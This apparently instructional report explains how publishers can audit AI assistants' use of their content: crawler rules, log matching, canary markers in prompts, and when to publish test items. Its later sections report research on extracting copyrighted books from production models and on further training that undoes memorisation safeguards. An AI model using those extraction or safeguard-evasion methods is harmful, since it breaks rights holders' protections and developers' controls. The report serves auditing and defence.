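Pages written for the test put no commercial work at risk. A publisher could post a short article about a minor event at its own office, with a few details that appear nowhere else, and ask the assistant about them. Putting the page behind the paywall would help answer the question that Bridgman and Owen couldn't. No other site would have a copy, so a correct answer would show that the text had got past the paywall, provided it had not leaked through a feed, a preview or the auditor's own prompt.

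A test page can't show how an assistant treats a major investigation that other outlets have summarised, or whether it used the publisher's archive last year. News publishers also shouldn't invent events to make a test page distinctive, since the assistant might repeat them to the public.

The publisher can also hide a marker in the page to check whether a model is later trained on it. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data (2026)* proposes several kinds, including some meant to survive paraphrasing. But a marker may not reveal training on conversation logs. When Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on retrieved documents, a test for random strings hidden in those documents did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54.

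### Admitting search crawlers but not training crawlers

Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, use separate crawlers for search and training. OpenAI calls its search crawler OAI-SearchBot and its training crawler GPTBot, and a site can admit the first while refusing the second. A publisher testing how ChatGPT cites its work therefore does not need to unblock GPTBot. If the publisher admits both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for search and training.

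Removing every block would also let in crawlers unrelated to the audit. One is CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use for training. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry's technical standards body, IPTC, found that 41 percent of the sites it checked block CCBot.

A shared training opt-out should eventually make the separation simpler. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that the four companies support a single robots.txt signal for refusing training. But at Google the signal will also stop Gemini from basing answers on the site's pages, so a publisher that uses it to refuse training can't test Gemini's retrieval. OpenAI said on 30 October 2026, in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, that it aimed to implement the signal "in the coming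 months". Until it does, publishers need the rule that names GPTBot.

Anthropic began recognising the signal the same day, but gives priority to any rule that names its training crawler, ClaudeBot. If a publisher allows ClaudeBot for an audit and forgets to remove that rule afterwards, it will override the general refusal.

All of this depends on developers following robots.txt. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) makes this point about the new signal, and it applies to the older rules too. OpenAI also warns that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User, the program that opens a page when a user's question calls for it. A search crawler still delivers the full text to the developer, so the publisher relies on the company to keep its search and training data apart. A licence or audit agreement should cover copies made for search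 as well as prompts.

OpenAI needs about 24 hours to adjust its search results after a site changes its robots.txt file, so a publisher that tests sooner may get results that reflect the old rules.

### Comparing server logs with citations

A publisher's web server records the time of each page request, along with the visitor's IP address and the name of the software as given in the request. An auditor can note when they send the assistant each question, then look for a matching request in the server's records. This sends the developer nothing beyond the questions, and any match, together with the citations, can help the auditor work out how the assistant got its answer.

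| Visit in the log | Answer | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Cites the page | The assistant read the page and credited it |
| Yes | Doesn't cite the page | It used the page without credit, or read it and used something else |
| No | Cites the page | It used a stored copy or a search summary, or added the link without reading the page |
| No | Doesn't cite the page but gives its distinctive facts | It found another site's copy, used a stored copy, or the model knew the facts from training |

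Anyone can make a program that calls itself ChatGPT-User, so the auditor should check visits against the IP addresses that OpenAI publishes. These addresses change, and so do the crawlers' full names. PPC Land notes that a filter written for GPTBot version 1.0 no longer matches the crawler, which OpenAI's documentation now lists as version 1.4. An auditor using an old filter could wrongly conclude that the crawler never visited.

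On a popular article, visits prompted by the test will be mixed with visits prompted by other users' questions. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that site owners have sometimes seen more than one OpenAI bot arrive for a single prompt. If another company delivers the publisher's pages from its own servers, the auditor will also need that company's logs.

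The log is much easier to interpret when the page was written for the test, because hardly anyone else has a reason to ask about it. But even a perfect match shows only that the developer's software fetched the page, not what the developer did with the text afterwards.

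## Publishing the results and checking whether the prompts were reused

An auditor who publishes every passage, prompt and answer lets other people repeat the test and find its mistakes, but also gives the material to any developer whose crawler visits the page. For example, a publisher might negotiate terms that keep 200 paywalled passages out of one company's training data. If the report then prints those passages in an appendix, developers that had no part in the audit could train on them.

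Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center faced this choice with CJR's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024). They gave ChatGPT's search feature 200 quotes from 20 publishers and asked for the source of each. It got 153 partly or entirely wrong. Before publication, they described their method and findings to OpenAI but did not share the data, which they later posted on GitHub. An OpenAI spokesperson said the center had withheld its data and methodology, and complained that misattribution was "hard to address" without them.

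The complaint about the data is partly fair, since an engineer can't trace a wrong link without knowing which quote produced it. But early access would have let OpenAI correct those 200 answers before anyone else could check them. Releasing the data doesn't seem to have led to a quick general fix. CJR's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News*, which covers the February 2025 test of eight chatbots, reported findings consistent with the earlier ones.

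### What to release, and when

Publishing only aggregate results reveals the least test material. In *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs*, Freeman, Rippe and colleagues (2024) tested several companies' models on 289 New York Times articles and withheld the texts because of copyright. They explained how they had chosen the articles and published averages for each group. Another researcher could assemble a similar collection from that description but couldn't check the original.

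That may be enough for academics with no stake in the result. A publisher seeking damages will face more suspicion and should let an independent reviewer see the items in confidence. It can also post them in an encrypted file on the day it announces the result and give the key only to the reviewer or a court's expert. The dated file shows that nobody swapped the items later. Jacovi and colleagues' rule is to leave the key beside the file, which isn't safe enough against a hostile developer.

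Some auditors delay publication to give developers time to respond. In August 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues found that they could get four commercial models to reproduce parts of copyrighted books. One of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reproduced nearly all of two books. The researchers told the developers on 9 September and waited 90 days before publishing, as computer security researchers often do after finding a flaw. On 29 November they noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in the Claude app. When the 90 days ended, their method still worked on some of the systems. They then published *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), but released full comparisons of output and original only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are out of copyright.

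The model behind the paper's most striking result was gone from the app before the result was published. The paper doesn't attribute this to the warning, and developers routinely retire old models. In computer security, delaying publication after a warning protects users while the company repairs its product, but in a licensing dispute it gives the developer three months to block the outputs that the rights holder needs as evidence. Before telling the developer anything, a rights holder should save the complete outputs, with dates and model versions, and have an independent witness repeat the test.

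By keeping some test items unpublished, an auditor can later check whether a fix works beyond the published ones. Suppose an auditor randomly divides 200 excerpts, publishes 100 and withholds the rest, and the assistant gets 60 in each group wrong. If it gets 10 of the published excerpts and 55 of the withheld ones wrong a year later, that would suggest the developer had corrected the published cases without fixing the underlying fault. If errors had instead fallen to 15 in both groups, the improvement would probably be general.

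Testing the reserved excerpts also sends them to the developer, so they can serve this purpose only once. The safest rule is to retire each item after one use, except for reruns that track how a product changes. A daily newspaper can easily replace 200 passages every quarter, but a 100,000-word novel contains only about 900 passages of 110 words, so the same schedule would use up most of it in a year.

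### When a fix hides the evidence

In its January 2024 reply to the Times, OpenAI wrote that it had taken down a ChatGPT feature in July 2023, as soon as it learned that the feature could reproduce real-time content in unintended ways. OpenAI didn't say who had found the problem.

The Times's lawsuit against OpenAI is the best-documented case in which models may have changed after an auditor published examples. The complaint, filed in December 2023, listed 100 articles that the newspaper said OpenAI's models had memorised, some with near-exact matches about 2,000 characters long. Freeman and colleagues tried to reproduce those matches at least six months later and couldn't. They suggest that OpenAI had changed the models, or that the Times hadn't described all of its set-up.

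They also counted how often each model refused to answer or a filter blocked its output. The ranges in the table cover three ways of prompting the models.

| Times articles | GPT-4 refused or blocked | Claude Opus refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Listed in the complaint | 52–69% | 36–73% |
| Others, published by December 2022 | 3–4% | 15–83% |
| Published after the models' training | 0–1% | 7–66% |

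Claude Opus often refused to recite articles of every kind, including ones that could not have been in its training data. GPT-4 rarely refused except on the articles in the complaint. Freeman and colleagues think OpenAI probably introduced aggressive filtering in response to the litigation.

The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Other websites had widely copied the articles in the complaint, and GPT-4 had memorised those articles better than the rest, so a filter for any long match with training text would also have blocked them more often. The researchers had no measurements from before the lawsuit to compare with.

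Whatever the reason for the blocking, it doesn't show that OpenAI removed the articles from the model. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) examined how much copyrighted text remains in models with such safeguards. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B could reproduce large parts of the tested books, while the assistant version reproduced almost nothing. After the researchers trained the assistant further on a single novelist's work, it regained most of the recall, including for books by other writers.

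Three commercial models showed the same effect, reproducing up to 85 to 90 percent of some books after further training. Before that training, GPT-4o had never produced an exact match longer than 26 words. The models had evidently stored the text already, since the books under test weren't in the further training data, and training on machine-written stories led them to reproduce very little.

So if a model recites an article in March but not in June, the auditor knows that the output changed but not whether the developer removed the article. A filter may also miss some copying. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) found that a filter for exact matches in GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant, let through slightly altered copies. Lau and colleagues warn that a provider could also disrupt their membership test by deliberately perturbing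 the model's output.

If a contract requires a developer to remove a work, a chat that shows no sign of the work should therefore not count as proof. The contract could instead require evidence that the developer retrained the model without the work, or a test of the weights with the filters switched off. That test could run in a secure enclave so that the rights holder doesn't receive the weights.

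### A check for reused prompts

The developer may have added the audit prompts to its training data. An auditor can look for signs of this by putting random markers in some of the prompts, withholding matching markers, and comparing how the developer's next model responds to the two sets. No published study appears to have tried this with audit prompts sent to a commercial developer, so the procedure below is based on the marker tests described earlier.

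1. On a private computer, generate 400 random strings of 20 tokens each and group them into 200 pairs.
2. Toss a coin for each pair to decide which string to send. Deposit a dated, encrypted record of the results with a third party.
3. Run the audit as usual. After the assistant answers each question, send the chosen string in a follow-up message and ask the assistant to repeat it. Keep the other string offline.
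4. When the developer releases a model that it trained after the audit, measure the model's loss on both strings in every pair.
5. Count the pairs in which the sent string has the lower loss.

The auditor sends the string after the answer so that it doesn't affect the audit. The auditor also has the assistant repeat the string, because a developer may train its models to predict only the assistant's side of a conversation.

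If the developer never trained on the prompts, the sent strings should win about 100 of the 200 comparisons, and would win 115 or more only about 2 percent of the time. A count of 130 would be strong evidence that the sent strings had reached the training data, provided the auditor hadn't leaked them some other way. The passages in the same conversations would then probably have reached it too, although the developer could have removed them.

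The check detects training more often when the training leaves a stronger trace. The table uses an invented figure for that strength, a 60 percent chance that each sent string beats its partner after a model is trained on the prompts.

| Pairs compared | Wins needed | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 13% |
| 50 | 33 | 1.6% | 24% |
| 200 | 115 | 2.0% | 79% |

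An auditor who used only 20 pairs would fail to detect the training about seven times in eight. Extra markers contain none of the protected work, so the auditor has little reason to use so few.

Even with 200 pairs, a negative result is weak evidence that the prompts were not reused. The strings and their repetitions come to about 8,000 tokens, or one part in two billion of a 15-trillion-token corpus, and the true advantage could be much smaller than 60 to 40. Text that appears only a few times in training often has no visible effect on a model's output. In one of Freeman and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's longest exact match averaged 33 characters for ordinary Times articles that were probably in its training data, and 29 for articles published too late to be included. For the widely copied articles in the complaint, the average was 65.

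The developer may also have discarded the strings as junk, saved the conversations for a later model, or used them only to decide what other data to collect. None of this would show up in the comparison.

Markers that resemble ordinary writing might survive data cleaning better. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) produces them by asking a language model for text that fits in with the training data but is unique. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks words, makes the text stranger until it becomes a random string. The researchers generated their markers with the model they were going to audit. An outside auditor shouldn't do this through the developer's API, because the developer would then receive the unsent markers too. Running an open-weight model on a private machine avoids this problem.

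A second account would make a negative result more informative. The auditor could send another 200 markers, with no protected text, through a consumer account that allows training. If the next model shows a trace of those markers but not of the ones sent under a training exclusion, the exclusion probably had some effect. If it shows no trace of either set, the check may be too weak to detect anything.

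In the closest published method, which Chen and colleagues tried on their own models, the auditor uploads marked documents. To make sure the service retrieves them, the auditor asks questions matched to the documents and checks that the answers refer to their contents. This method needs only the model's answers if training on the documents noticeably changes the model's behaviour, whereas comparing paired strings requires token probabilities.

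Running the comparison through an ordinary API also uses up the markers, because it gives the developer both halves of every pair. To check four successive models, an auditor would have to split the 200 pairs into groups of 50, which would cut the chance of detection at each check from 79 to 24 percent. The four checks together would also have about a 6 percent chance of at least one false alarm. If the next model is open-weight, or the developer agrees to an enclave, the auditor can compare all 200 pairs every time without revealing them.

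### Whether helping the developer is a cost

The precautions so far are based on the view that any help to the developer is a loss. People who test AI systems for safety or bias generally take the opposite view, because an unfixed failure keeps harming people. The public broadcasters' toolkit of news errors was based on the same reasoning.

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system that helps ordinary users find and report harmful output. Forty-five students used it to test Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and wrote 164 reports, most of which compared pictures from different prompts. Ten people who evaluate generative AI for companies then read the reports and found them useful for deciding what to fix. The reports weren't about their own systems, so the study doesn't show that any company would have acted.

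In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people test AI shopping assistants and showed the records to four industry practitioners. The practitioners wanted failures they could reproduce, so that they could run the same test again after a fix. That request is sensible when an assistant gives dangerous advice, but in a licensing audit, giving the developer a reproducible failure means giving them a complete test item, which often contains a protected passage.

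The longest record of how companies respond to audits comes from facial recognition. In 2018 an audit called Gender Shades reported that software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the products again. Within seven months all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, still misjudged the sex of 31 and 23 percent of darker-skinned women, respectively.

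The improvement is more convincing because the auditors had not given the test photographs to the companies or the public before the second test. It is also good evidence that a company can fix a fault without receiving the test items. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker, because nobody had measured their earlier error rates.

Raji reached a more cautious conclusion a year later in *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020), which used photographs of 80 celebrities to test Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a smaller company. At judging sex, the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups was at most half a percentage point for Microsoft and Amazon, but 19 points for Clarifai, which no public audit of this task had covered. At judging age, the gap was about 29 points for both Microsoft and Amazon. The larger companies seemed to have reduced the gap on the task that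 auditors had publicised and neglected the other.

Raji and colleagues also question whether making these systems more accurate was worthwhile. Software that sorts faces into male and female can harm transgender and non-binary people even when it works as designed, and an audit aimed only at better accuracy can make the task seem acceptable. IBM built its Diversity in Faces dataset to address the failures that Gender Shades found, but Raji and colleagues criticise it for using photographs from the picture-sharing site Flickr of people who had not agreed to be in a facial recognition dataset. They also point out that researchers can lose access to systems as a result of audits. IBM removed facial recognition from its public API in September 2019, and Kairos put its service behind an expensive paywall.

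None of this research concerned copyright, but the objections carry over fairly well. A developer that learns it has wrongly credited a newspaper might respond by collecting more of the newspaper's work without a licence. The newspaper would then have helped improve the accuracy of a product built partly on its own unlicensed articles.

The newspaper would also have done the work without pay. WeAudit's users tried about five sets of prompts for every report they filed, and Deng and colleagues call this effort "invisible labor" that the companies benefiting from it should pay for. They acknowledge that, with a system like theirs, the company still decides whether to act. A publisher that negotiates a licence can address both problems by setting a fee for reports and a deadline for repairs.

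OpenAI's public position implies that such help has little training value. In its reply to the Times, OpenAI argued that no single source, including the newspaper, matters much to what its models learn. If that is true of a whole newspaper, a few hundred excerpts are worth almost nothing as general training text. But OpenAI had an interest in making this claim, since it was arguing against paying for that text, and the claim doesn't address the value of a report that identifies a specific fault.

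The two companies were also arguing about different things. OpenAI promised to drive recitation down to zero, while The Times's lawyer, Ian Crosby, replied that the post "concedes that OpenAI used The Times's work" to build ChatGPT (Fortune, 2024). Stopping recitation does not remedy a rights holder's complaint about training, and helping the developer stop it may weaken the rights holder's case. A licensee's partner that wants correct links, however, audits the model to get the developer to fix them.

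Even a rights holder in litigation may want some errors corrected. In the Tow Center's 2024 test, ChatGPT attributed a reader's letter in the Orlando Sentinel to Time magazine. The Sentinel is suing OpenAI, but its readers would benefit from the correct attribution. The newspaper could report the mistake by giving the letter's public web address and ChatGPT's wrong answer, without sharing the evidence for its copyright claim.
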